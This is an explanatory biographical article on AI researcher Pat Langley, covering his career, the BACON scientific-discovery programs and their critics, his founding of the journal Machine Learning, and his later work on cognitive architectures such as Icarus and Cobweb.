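# Pat Langley: career and views, from Herbert Simon's student to director of ISLE

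## Training, posts and honors from 1979 to 2026

Pat Langley is an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information. Langley earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1979 under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and directs the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise (ISLE), a small nonprofit in Palo Alto, California. In between, Langley held university posts, worked on a project at a NASA laboratory and had a job with a car maker. Langley is best known for BACON, a series of programs that find numerical laws in data, and for founding the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986.

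Much of what Langley later argued about AI comes from a way of working that Simon's group took for granted in the 1970s, so the ideas are covered here before the posts.

### Ideas from Carnegie Mellon

Simon came to computing from political science and the study of how organizations make decisions. He completed the Logic Theorist with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in 1956. By many accounts it was the first AI program, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Simon also wanted to explain human thought, and held that a program could itself be the explanation. If a program solves a problem by the same steps as a person, its rules are a theory of how that person thought, and a psychologist can test the theory by comparing the program's steps with the person's. A program that reaches the right answer in a way no person could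 may still be useful, but it is a bad theory of human thought. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon applied this method to how scientists think in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*.

Such programs work with symbol structures, which are expressions whose parts stand for things and whose arrangement stands for a relation between them. For example, the list (on cup table) can stand for the fact that a cup is on a table, and swapping the last two symbols changes the meaning to a table being on a cup. A program can compare the list with a pattern such as (on *anything* table), take it apart, or build new lists from the pieces. People can read the list too, which helps them understand why a program did what it did.

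Solving a problem means getting from one symbol structure, the starting state, to another, the goal, by a series of permitted steps. The number of possible series grows quickly. With ten choices at every step, there are a million ways to take six steps and ten billion ways to take ten. Heuristic search therefore generates and tests possible steps, but uses rules of thumb to choose which to try first and which to ignore. A driver looking for a route from Pittsburgh to Palo Alto, for instance, tries the westbound roads and never looks at most of the map. A rule of thumb can mislead, however, because the best route may begin with a few miles east.

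Much of this work uses means-ends analysis, a rule of thumb in which a problem solver finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then picks a step that would reduce it. If that step is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a smaller problem with its own goal. For example, someone who needs to be at the airport picks a taxi to cover the distance, realizes they have to phone for one, and looks for the phone.

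A production system is one way to put all this into a running program. It consists of if-then rules, called productions, and a working memory of symbol structures that describe the current situation. A rule for subtraction might be "if the top digit in a column is smaller than the bottom one, then borrow ten from the next column." On each cycle, the program compares the conditions of every rule with working memory, chooses among the rules that match, and carries out the chosen rule's actions. Those actions change the memory, so different rules match on the next cycle.

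How to choose when several rules match is a design decision, and Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, describe how different systems make it. In ACT-R, a system that psychologists use to model human behavior, each rule has a utility:

utility = (value of the goal × probability of success) − expected cost

Suppose the goal is worth 20. A rule that succeeds nine times in ten and takes 5 units of time scores 13, and a quicker rule that succeeds six times in ten and takes 1 unit scores 11. ACT-R adds some random noise to the scores and fires the rule with the highest, so it usually picks the slower rule. Soar, a system that John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed, treats the lack of a clear choice as an impasse. It sets a new goal of working out which step to take, then stores the result as a new rule so that the same impasse need not recur. Soar therefore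 learns by adding readable rules, whereas a neural network learns by adjusting many numbers at once.

Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and Soar, specify the memories and processes of an intelligent agent that stay the same from task to task. By 2009, researchers were divided over Simon's aim of matching human behavior. ACT-R's users mostly reported close fits to human reaction times and error rates, while Soar's users cared more about building agents with impressive abilities, such as flying simulated fighter aircraft in military exercises. Langley and colleagues saw no conflict between the two goals, but chose to judge architectures by the intelligent behavior they produce rather than by how well they match psychological experiments. They differed in this from Simon, who considered that match a major goal.

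### From Pittsburgh to Auckland

Langley was publishing in this tradition before finishing the doctorate. The earliest entries on the *Pat Langley* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, are two conference papers from 1977. Langley wrote one with Newell and four others about the problems of building a production system that people could instruct. The other introduced BACON, also a production system.

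Arizona State University, which later hired Langley, recorded a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in ASU News' *Psychology Department Welcomes Three New Faculty Members*, but gave no year, department or dissertation title. The department and title remain unconfirmed. Psychology is a reasonable guess because it was Simon's department, but students don't always take their degrees in their supervisor's department.

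After his doctorate, Langley stayed in Pittsburgh as a researcher. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, October 1982) gives an address at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, though the report also has a psychology department cover. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, September 1984) gives the same address and acknowledges a contract from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy.

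By July 1985 Langley was at the University of California, Irvine. *Discovering Qualitative Empirical Laws* (Langley, Simon and colleagues, 1985) lists him in its Department of Information and Computer Science, and Simon still in Pittsburgh. He therefore probably moved between September 1984 and July 1985, though printed addresses can be out of date. *A Framework for Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Nordhausen, 1986), dated September 1986, also gives the Irvine address. It has the same naval contract number as the Pittsburgh report of 1984, so the funding seems to have moved with him.

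The date Langley left Irvine is unconfirmed. The next firm date is March 1992, when NASA's Ames Research Center in California published *Artificial Intelligence Research Branch 1992 Progress Report and Future Plans*. The branch had about 60 full-time and visiting scientists and engineers, 22 of them with doctorates in computer science or related fields. The report's contents list Langley under "Inhouse and Collaborative Projects", separately from the university researchers whom the branch paid through outside grants. The heading does not show whether he was on NASA's staff.

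Langley developed his own cognitive architecture, Icarus. The version he and his colleagues described in 2009 stores knowledge as concepts, which describe situations, and skills, which break a goal into ordered subgoals. On each cycle, Icarus works out which concepts apply to what the agent perceives, then looks for a skill that leads from the goal down to an action the agent can take at once. If there is none, it uses means-ends analysis and saves any solution as a new skill. Langley published a design for Icarus in 1991 and was still writing about its evolution in 2018, after changing employers several times.

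When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Langley a Fellow in 1997, it listed his affiliations as ISLE and the Research and Technology Center of the car maker Daimler-Benz. The start and end dates of the Daimler-Benz post are unconfirmed, but the post fits well with his publications from the next two years. dblp lists papers on predicting how long a car trip will take, choosing highway lanes, giving drivers route advice and improving road maps with satellite positioning data. These papers are part of Langley's practical work, which is less well known than his research on scientific discovery.

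On his home page, *Pat Langley*, which survives in a copy from 2007, Langley claimed three roles at once: director of ISLE, head of the Computational Learning Laboratory at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, and consulting professor of Symbolic Systems. The survey of cognitive architectures supports the second, since Langley gave that laboratory as his affiliation. The journal accepted the survey in July 2006 but did not print it until 2009, so it is better evidence for 2006. The start and end dates of the Stanford appointments are unconfirmed.

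Langley next joined Arizona State University as a professor, with an appointment split between psychology and the School of Informatics. ASU News reported before the spring of 2008 that Langley had joined "in the past year," which puts the start in 2007 or shortly before. The end date is unconfirmed.

The last university in the sequence is Auckland, in New Zealand. The official biography for Langley's talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, lists him as Honorary Professor of Computer Science at the University of Auckland and director of ISLE. The announcement is undated, but it cites a 2019 conference paper, and the host, Patrick Winston, died in July of that year, so the biography was current in early 2019 or slightly before. A second undated biography, for Langley's seminar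 *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, omits Auckland. The honorary post may have lapsed in the meantime, or Langley may have shortened the text.

### The institute in Palo Alto

Langley has stayed with ISLE through changes in other posts since at least 1997. According to Cause IQ's *Institute for the Study of Learning & Expertise*, a summary of the institute's tax data, ISLE dates from 1988 and has four employees. It is a charity under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts. Langley has long been its director, but who founded it is unconfirmed.

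The institute's money comes mainly from grants. ProPublica's *Institute For The Study Of Learning And Expertise* reproduces figures from the institute's tax returns for the fiscal years 2011 to 2023, which end in September. Over those thirteen years ISLE took in about $7.3 million, some 70 percent of it from contributions, which on these returns include grants as well as gifts. Most of the rest came from investments and miscellaneous income. The only program Cause IQ names is a research grant labeled "ONR-RAPID"; ONR usually stands for the Office of Naval Research. At MIT, Langley described PUG, an agent architecture that mixes symbolic and numeric descriptions and tests plans in simulation before acting on them, and planned to extend it to agents that explain themselves. Langley credited the same office with funding PUG, more than thirty years after the Navy funded Langley's research in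 1984.

The institute has spent only about $330,000 a year on average, and contributions alone covered its spending in ten of the thirteen years. Income peaked at $1.15 million in fiscal 2021. Net assets grew from just under $1 million in 2011 to $3.5 million by September 2023, enough to cover more than eleven years of expenses at the 2023 rate. The institute can therefore survive a gap between grants, and its director does not have to follow every change in funders' interests.

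The director's duties have to be inferred, but the filings suggest that ISLE's administration is small. In fiscal 2011 ISLE paid $132,000 in wages to people other than its officers. From 2016 to 2022 it paid none, and in 2023 it paid about $10,000. The officers are also research colleagues. Daniel Shapiro, the treasurer, and Wayne Iba, a board member, have written papers with Langley over many years. Cause IQ also lists Ed Katz as executive director, evidently the Edward Katz who coauthored recent work on agents with Langley. Directing ISLE therefore seems to consist mostly of running a small research group, in which the director wins the grants, does much of the research and writes the papers.

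### Honors, output and present roles

Langley's best-documented honor is the 1997 AAAI fellowship. AAAI elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more, and elected five that year, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The citation credits Langley with cognitive models of scientific discoveries and with a "founding role in the emergence of machine learning". It fairly summarizes the first half of Langley's career and describes the discovery programs as models of thinking, as Simon would have. Langley is also a Fellow of the Cognitive Science Society, which elects researchers for sustained excellence and influence on its field. The society's *Society Fellows* list gives neither a year nor a citation, so the date of that election is unconfirmed.

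According to both official biographies, Langley has published over 300 papers and five books. dblp lists about 185 entries, including editorials and a few duplicates, and only one book that he wrote alone, *Elements of Machine Learning* (1994). This gap is no reason to doubt the larger number, because dblp concentrates on computer science and is incomplete even there. For example, it omits the 2017 conference paper on PUG that Langley cited at MIT. The biographies' figure is round and did not change between the two texts, so it is better treated as a minimum than as a count.

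The latest dated record of Langley's position at ISLE is the institute's tax return for the year to September 2023, which lists Langley as president and director. The Internal Revenue Service received it in August 2024. dblp lists ISLE as Langley's only affiliation, on a page that includes a paper on integrated systems for scientific discovery from AAAI's 2024 conference, a paper on learning knowledge for planning from the 2025 conference, and a 2025 journal article with Katz on how embodied agents reason about space. The Cognitive Science Society still listed Langley as a Fellow while it took nominations in autumn 2026, but there is no statement from that year that Langley directs ISLE.

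## The BACON programs and the automation of scientific discovery

Langley's first large project at Carnegie Mellon aimed to show that a computer can find scientific laws through the kind of search people use to solve puzzles. Many philosophers had denied that discovery follows any method, which would mean that it can't be programmed. In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai counts Albert Einstein, Carl Hempel and Karl Popper among them, and mentions the chemist Kekulé, who got the idea for benzene's hexagonal structure from a dream.

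In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argued that discovery does not need a theory of its own, because a big discovery breaks down into smaller problems that take the same mental processes to solve as any other problem. They granted that science differs from ordinary puzzles in that it can take many people many years and its goals are often vague. Darwin, for instance, was looking only for a way to put the facts of biology in order.

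Simon and his coauthors argued that experts in a well-understood field have methods tailored to it, so they mostly recognize what to do and then calculate. Nobody has such methods for unexplored territory, so even a great scientist there has to rely on heuristic search and other "weak" methods, which need little knowledge of the subject, and makes false starts as a beginner would. They found it ironic that revolutionary science should look more like a novice's work than routine science does. They also saw in this a reason to hope that a program with a few general rules could make substantial progress.

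### BACON's rules and Kepler's third law

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) traces a predecessor of BACON to a study that Gerwin published in 1974. Gerwin gave people ten pairs of numbers generated by a function such as y = x² sin x + ln x, with some random error, asked them to find the function, and recorded what they said as they worked. Gerwin's program did the same task by guessing one part of the function, subtracting that part from the data and looking for a pattern in what remained.

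Langley's 1977 paper *BACON* described a first version of the program, which worked in an artificial two-dimensional universe of labeled objects. The programmer chose the laws by which the objects moved and the basic attributes the program could read, such as position, color and velocity. At first the program examined these attributes at random. When one of its rules matched a regularity, the program built a new attribute from the old ones, such as acceleration from velocity, and examined that next. It never dropped a hypothesis, and dealt with counterexamples by adding exceptions. Unlike Gerwin's program, it could not cope with errors in the data.

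The rules that made BACON well known are very simple:

- If a term has the same value throughout the data, state a law that it is constant.
- If two terms rise together, form their ratio and examine it.
- If one term rises as the other falls, form their product and examine it.

Another rule detects straight-line relations. The program treats every new term as data, so it can apply the same rules again to that term. Langley and Zytkow credit this repetition with much of the program's power.

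Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go around once. The first numbbered version, BACON.1, received figures for three imaginary planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P². The value is 1 for every planet, and the program states this as a law. The same rules allow other routes. For instance, D²/P rises with P, so the program could form their ratio, D²/P², and multiply it by D to get D³/P².

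### From BACON.3 to the 1987 book

BACON.1 could relate only two variables at a time, and BACON.2 added a search for constant derivatives. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) presented a program that could run several experiments and relate their results. Langley developed the approach in a 1981 article, *Data-Driven Discovery of Physical Laws*.

For example, to relate a gas's pressure P, temperature T, quantity N and volume V, the program first holds T and N fixed, varies P, and finds that PV is constant. It then changes T, repeats the experiment and gets a different constant. These constants become the data for the next level, where PV rises with absolute temperature and PV/T is constant. Repeating the process for different quantities of gas gives PV/NT = 8.32, the ideal gas law.

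BACON.4 could work with objects that had names but no numerical values. Suppose battery A drives currents of 2, 4 and 6 units through three wires. The program postulates a property of the wires and gives it the values 2, 4 and 6. So far this is circular, and Alai compares it to explaining that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But if battery B then drives 3, 6 and 9 units through the same wires, the current is 1.5 times the property for every wire, which the definition did not guarantee. Physicists call the property conductance. Simon and his coauthors called such terms intrinsic properties and noted that they make laws more economical. For ten blocks joined in pairs by springs, ten masses replace a table of a hundred acceleration ratios.

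In *BACON.5*, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981) added a simple kind of reasoning by analogy. In a collision between two objects, once the program had found how the first object's velocities entered the law, it assumed that the second object's entered in the same way. This saved a good deal of search, but a person had to specify which variables were of the same type. BACON.5 also used each hypothesis to reduce the data it had to process later.

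| Version | Main addition | Laws rediscovered | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON.1 | Rules for constants, ratios, products and straight lines | Kepler's third law, Boyle's law, Ohm's law, Galileo's law of uniform acceleration | Alai |
| BACON.3 | Several variables and levels of description | Ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Galileo's pendulum law, and versions of Kepler's, Ohm's and Galileo's acceleration laws | Langley |
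| BACON.4 | Intrinsic properties | Relative atomic weights, Gay-Lussac's law for volumes of reacting gases, Black's specific heat law, Snell's law | Langley and Zytkow |
| BACON.5 | Analogy between similar variables | Snell's law, conservation of momentum, Black's law, Joule's conservation of energy | Langley and colleagues |

Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow brought this work together in the 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, which also covers three programs for chemistry. GLAUBER sorts substances into classes such as acids and alkalis, DALTON works out molecular structures, and STAHL infers what substances consist of. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston described burning charcoal as giving off phlogiston and leaving ash. STAHL concludes from such descriptions that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash, but it reaches the modern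 answers when the reactions are described in terms of oxygen. So its conclusions depend heavily on how someone has already interpreted the experiments.

### Objections and the authors' replies

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made a similar point against BACON. They argued that AI programs that start from hand-coded descriptions skip perception, the work of making sense of raw data, and therefore give a distorted picture of thought. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON had two columns of numbers. They accused BACON's developers of unintended hindsight and called its world one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data," in a passage that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*.

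The record supports them. Heeffer writes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that Langley and his coauthors admitted in their 1987 book that they had contrived BACON.1's planetary data to fit Kepler's law exactly. For Snell's law, which relates the angles of a light ray before and after it enters a new medium, they gave BACON.4 the sines of the angles and so supplied the hardest idea in the law. In the table that Heeffer reprints, three of the nine sines for the second angle are greater than 1, which is impossible, so nobody can have measured them.

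Real historical data could have led BACON to the wrong law. Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water gives refraction angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees for incoming angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The increases between refraction angles shrink by exactly half a degree each time, because someone had smoothed the figures to fit a pattern. Heeffer found that the table fits a quadratic formula perfectly, and argues that an early BACON.5, which could fit such curves, would have found that formula instead of the sine law. Kepler distrusted a medieval table because he noticed the same kind of smoothing in it, but BACON had no rule for checking whether its data were reliable.

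Simon and colleagues had partly answered the critics in advance. In 1981 they said that there is no single activity called scientific discovery. Scientists also design experiments, invent instruments and devise theories, and BACON modeled only the search for regularities in data. In their 1987 book, they guessed that this search takes up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon described choosing how to represent a problem as a further search, and added that major discoveries often have to wait until someone finds a good representation. This is a sensible plan for research, but it is also a concession that BACON left out something important.

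Simon also listed BACON among programs that re-created discoveries from "the same initial conditions as the original discoverer." That is wrong for the contrived planets and the impossible sines, but more defensible for BACON.3, which used realistic distances for six planets and the angle each one moves through in a given time. Heeffer objects that Kepler had no table of such angles, but this is a minor point, since anyone who knows a planet's period can calculate its average daily angle by division.

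Simon had better evidence from an experiment with people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave fourteen subjects data equivalent to Kepler's, without labeling the variables or saying where the numbers came from, and tape-recorded them as they looked for a law. Four of them arrived at Kepler's third law, in which the period is proportional to the distance raised to the power 3/2. One more nearly got there. The recordings showed them mostly trying out possible functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon saw no special creative process in the successful subjects.

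The experiment is good evidence that the last step of Kepler's discovery does not require a genius. But it does not answer Chalmers and his coauthors, because the subjects also started with two columns of numbers that someone else had picked, and they knew they were looking for a law. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. He thought of it in March, rejected it after a faulty calculation and came back to it in May. Heeffer argues that Kepler started from ideas about geometrical and musical harmony and tested them against observations, which is the reverse of BACON's method. This fits Kepler's other work, but Heeffer admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler got the idea, so the case against BACON's account is weaker here than in optics.

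Heeffer also objects that another formula, P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10, gives the same periods as Kepler's law (1, 8 and 27) for distances of 1, 4 and 9. He suspects that BACON.1 found Kepler's law instead because its designers had set up the rules to find it. The rules favor laws made of products and ratios, and they cannot build a formula with three added terms and odd coefficients. But they were not made for Kepler's law alone, since they also led to Boyle's and Ohm's laws. Three data points are too few to test the program. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would distinguish the two formulas, because Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the other gives 69.

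Donald Gillies, as Alai reports, complained that Simon's programs had found no new laws. He preferred programs such as GOLEM, which in 1991 learned new rules for predicting part of a protein's structure, though the rules failed about 20 percent of the time. His complaint matters if BACON was meant to automate discovery, because that requires a program to find something its makers did not know. It does not matter if BACON was meant to model how people made past discoveries, since such a model should reproduce those discoveries and need not make new ones.

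### From equations to integrated systems

By 2000 there were many programs for scientific discovery. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, writes that computers had by then contributed to numerous discoveries that passed peer review. Researchers also extended BACON's search for equations. LAGRANGE, a 1995 program, found differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Later systems combined the search for a formula with statistical fitting, and in 2020 Cranmer and colleagues adapted neural networks to produce equations that people can read.

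An equation can fit the data without explaining them. Langley, Will Bridewell and others therefore worked on inductive process modeling, in which a program builds an explanation out of known kinds of process. Take a lake with a quantity A of algae and a quantity Z of tiny animals that eat them. Biologists know that algae grow and that animals graze, and can write each process as a term in an equation. One candidate model is:

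rate of change of A = gA − cAZ

The first term is growth and the second is grazing. The program tries different combinations of processes, adjusts numbers such as g and c to fit the measurements, and compares the results. A biologist can read the chosen model as a claim about what happens in the lake, and can reject it if a process makes no sense.

Langley's example of a real application is a model of Lake Glumsø in Denmark. In 2008, Atanasova and colleagues used this mix of search and fitting to produce a process model from measurements of several variables in the lake over time. In related work from 2011, Bohan and colleagues used logical inference instead. Their system constructed a food web of 45 species from population data and background knowledge about the sizes of invertebrates and which of them eat which.

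By 2024 Langley thought that the field had made good progress on the parts of discovery but had rarely combined them. Of the eight parts he listed, six produce knowledge: classifying things, finding qualitative laws, finding numeric laws, and building structural, causal and process models. The other two are gathering data and deciding what to measure. Langley thus answered the old complaint about BACON more fully than Simon did, because he counted choosing variables as part of discovery. He acknowledged that existing systems get around the problem of passing knowledge between the parts by "relying on developers to encode their inputs."

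Some systems had already combined several of the eight parts, though none that Langley reviews combines all of them. Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT, a descendant of BACON, ran experiments in a portable electrochemistry laboratory and tested the laws it found. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues reported in 2009, designed and ran experiments on yeast, then revised its model of how genes affect growth. Langley also includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein structures, because it learns from known structures and infers new ones.

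Langley proposes arranging the parts in roughly the order in which sciences have developed, so that categories come first, then laws, then explanations. The system would track which results depend on which, and when a category changed, it would revise the laws that use that category. Scientists could do any part of the work themselves if they preferred. His paper mentions generative AI only briefly, to point out that discovery programs have always generated their candidates instead of choosing from a fixed list.

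He suggests testing such a system in a simulated chemistry laboratory, where it would try to reproduce a century of progress. Because the designers would know the true laws, they could count how many the system got right and how many experiments it needed. If they also let the system choose its categories and variables, this would be the test that Chalmers and his coauthors found missing in BACON.

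## Founding editor of Machine Learning, then critic of its statistical turn

Langley started the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, a year before the book on BACON came out. His opening editorial, *On Machine Learning* (1986), explained why the subject needed a journal. Researchers in AI and psychology had neglected learning while they worked out how programs and people store and use knowledge. The resulting programs each did well in one domain but were not very general, and filling each one with knowledge took years of effort. Many researchers now hoped that learning programs would solve both problems.

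These researchers had met at workshops every two years since 1980, but the main journals open to them, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science*, published few papers on learning. Langley expected some readers to object that specialized journals would fragment AI. He answered that learning is part of problem solving, language and perception, so anyone who studied it would have to keep up with the rest of the field. This proved too hopeful, and by 2012 Langley was complaining that AI had fragmented.

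The field he described in 1986 looked a lot like his own work. Its researchers preferred symbols to numbers and heuristics to exact algorithms, without excluding numerical or exact methods. The first issue of Machine Learning included Ross Quinlan's survey of decision trees, a paper on learning from single examples, one on Soar, and one by Zytkow and Simon that compared STAHL with the early chemists.

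Langley expected most papers to describe a running program that improved with experience, but a new program was not enough on its own. He wanted authors to draw out principles that would apply to other programs, state their goals and assumptions, and give enough detail for a reader to rebuild the system. In a second editorial, *The Terminology of Machine Learning* (1986), he asked them to use terms clearly and consistently.

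### What counts as an experiment

In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) explained that an experiment means running a program many times, changing the algorithm, its background knowledge or the data, and measuring the effect. Running a program once and reporting that it learned something is a demonstration. In experiments, researchers usually measure performance, such as the percentage of new cases that the program classifies correctly.

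A researcher can study the algorithm by removing one component and seeing how much worse the program does. Langley called this a lesion, after neuroscientists' practice of removing part of an animal's brain to find out what that part does. A researcher can study the data by creating an artificial problem with a known answer and adding more and more errors to the examples. Langley thought the most interesting results would be interactions, where one method does better than another on one kind of data but worse on a different kind.

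He also wanted authors to compare their scores with what simple guessing would achieve and with the best score possible. If 90 percent of cases belong to one class, a program can score 90 percent by always guessing that class, so 91 percent is unimpressive. But if 30 percent of the labels are wrong at random, 69 percent is close to the best possible score.

Some of this advice is now out of date. Langley thought that researchers who controlled both the program and the data could usually do without repeated runs and statistical tests, except where something like the order of examples mattered. Few would agree today, because the results of training a neural network depend partly on chance.

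In his 1988 editorial, Langley noted that few papers compared different methods on the same tasks, and predicted that shared databases would make this more common. A public collection of data sets at Irvine did become popular, and comparing scores on it became routine. Decades later, in slides for the talk *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, Langley complained about "mindless 'bakeoffs'". He had not quite reversed himself, because he had already said in 1988 that experiments are worthwhile only if they help explain why a method succeeds or fails. But he had helped start the practice of comparing scores, which was much easier for others to copy than explaining the results.

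Langley had planned for the editors to change after three years, and in 1989 Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon took over. In his first editorial, Carbonell wrote that the journal had educated researchers and students very well, and he mostly credited Langley's insistence and hard work. A successor's first editorial is bound to be polite, so his criticism may be more informative than his praise. He thought the journal was still too slow to spread new results, so he divided the work among several editors to remove a bottleneck. He kept Langley's guidance for authors but asked for more papers on several topics, including neural networks.

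### Langley's own statistical work

Langley also worked on some of the simplest statistical methods. In 1992 he and Wayne Iba analyzed one-level decision trees, which classify a case by testing a single feature. The same year he, Iba and Kevin Thompson analyzed the naive Bayesian classifier, which combines evidence from many features, and in 1995 he and George John extended it.

Suppose a mechanic has records of twenty cars that would not start:

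| | Dead battery (10 cars) | Empty tank (10 cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Dim lights | 8 | 1 |
| Cold morning | 6 | 3 |

A one-level tree tests the more useful question, which here is whether the lights are dim. Predicting "battery" for dim lights and "tank" otherwise is correct for 17 of the 20 cars.

The naive Bayesian classifier uses both features. For a new car with dim lights on a cold morning, it multiplies the share of cars with each fault by the share of those cars that show each sign:

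battery: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

tank: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015

The battery is therefore 16 times as likely, so its probability is about 94 percent. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, among cars with the same fault, dim lights are no more common on cold mornings than on warm ones. This assumption is often false, but the method still works surprisingly well.

Because these methods are simple, Langley and his coauthors could calculate their expected accuracy from the number of examples and the amount of noise. The 1995 paper dealt with numerical features such as temperature. Most earlier versions of the method assumed that each class's values follow a bell curve. John and Langley instead put a small curve around every observed value and added the curves together, which greatly reduced errors on some data sets.

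But the classifier contains no knowledge of what a battery does, and it cannot determine what to try next if a new battery doesn't help. Langley's later criticism was about abilities like these.

### The complaint about narrowness

As early as 1997, while working for Daimler-Benz, Langley wrote in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that recent research had concentrated on simple classification and simple reactive behavior, and had lost touch with AI's aim of building complete agents. He returned to the subject in 2011 with *The Changing Science of Machine Learning*, published in the journal *Machine Learning*. That year he also organized an AAAI symposium on "cognitive systems", his name for research that still aimed to build complete agents.

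EIS, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, recorded Langley's diagnosis in its *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011). He gave four causes for AI's narrowing:

- Faster computers with more storage let "dumb methods" work on limited problems.
- Numerical measures of progress encouraged small improvements on familiar problems.
- Researchers suffered from "theorem envy", and the later slides add that this favored simple tasks for which they could guarantee the best answer.
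- Narrow products made money.

Langley concedes a lot in the first cause, where he admits that the methods worked. His list explains why people might have been tempted away from a better approach, but it omits the possibility that the older approach had stalled. He was right that the field had changed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, says that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, and that neural networks did not start the later move toward probability.

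Langley's alternative was to study high-level cognition, represent knowledge in structured form, build whole systems, learn from research on people, and leave room for exploratory work. He counted tasks such as proving theorems, diagnosing faults, holding extended conversations and making plans as high-level cognition, but not recognizing familiar objects or carrying out physical skills, which dogs and cats can also do.

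The symposium had 76 registrants and received 50 papers, according to *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Fall Symposia* (2012). That was a good turnout for a first meeting, though far smaller than at the main machine learning conferences. Participants asked how to judge a complete system, since standard test problems were too narrow but a demonstration on one new problem proved little. The EIS report's writer had built a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft and planned to test it against people.

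In 2012 Langley founded a second journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, with a two-page editorial, *A New Journal for Cognitive Systems*. The essay that followed it, *The Cognitive Systems Paradigm*, criticized most recent AI research for producing "impressive but narrow idiot savants." Its conclusion, which Dave Raggett (2021) quoted in an email to a web standards group, calls for systems that combine inference, problem solving and language in less constrained settings. Langley has also helped to organize the cognitive systems community's conference, which has the same name as the journal.

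### What Icarus builds

Langley wanted researchers to build systems like Icarus, his cognitive architecture. In *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, he described such work as an attempt to develop unified theories of the mind.

Icarus ties each skill to the concept that the skill makes true. In a driving task, for example, the agent perceives lane markings and the angle of the steering wheel. It uses these to infer simple concepts, such as being in a lane, and combines them into a broader one, such as driving properly along a street. A skill for driving properly lists the simpler conditions to bring about, and the skills for those conditions break down into actions such as turning the wheel.

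Suppose the agent's goal is to get out of a parking lot, but the gate is shut and it has no skill for this situation. Its knowledge includes the facts that driving through the gate would put it on the street and that the gate must be open first. So it makes opening the gate a subgoal, finds that pressing a button would do it, presses the button and drives out. From this one experience, Icarus stores a skill that a person can read: to get onto the street, get the gate open, then drive through. The next time, it can use the skill without any search.

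At the 2011 symposium, Dongkyu Choi described additions to Icarus for learning from failures and from observation, and Paul Schermerhorn described work to connect it to software that controls robots. But as with BACON, developers supply a good deal by hand. In the parking lot, they would have to define a gate and tell the agent what the button does, and for many real tasks that would be most of the work.

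### Learning from a few examples

By 2022 Langley, then also affiliated with Stanford's Center for Design Research, had turned the complaint into a list of requirements. In *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning* (2022), he challenged researchers to build programs that learn as people do, using mathematics and driving as examples. The published abstract lists seven features of human learning, but Langley's summary for a workshop that September lists six.

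A child learning arithmetic shows all six features. The child's knowledge is modular, with carrying and borrowing learned as separate skills, and these can be combined in a problem that needs both. Learning is piecemeal and incremental, because the child picks up one piece at a time, from one experience after another. It is also guided by what the child already knows, which makes it fast, so a few examples are enough. Training a neural network usually means adjusting a very large number of shared values over a huge set of examples, so it lacks most of these features.

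Langley named four programs that pass: Cobweb, Prodigy, SAGE and MIL. Douglas Fisher published Cobweb in 1987. *Efficient Induction of Language Models Via Probabilistic Concept Formation* (MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley, 2022) describes Langley's own attempt, based on Cobweb, to build a program that learns language.

Cobweb sorts cases into a tree of concepts, with general ones at the top. Each concept keeps counts of the features of the cases under it. When a new case arrives, Cobweb moves it down the tree and at each level considers adding it to an existing concept, creating a new one, merging two or splitting one. It chooses the option with the highest category utility:

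category utility = (1/n) × Σ P(child) × (G(child) − G(parent))

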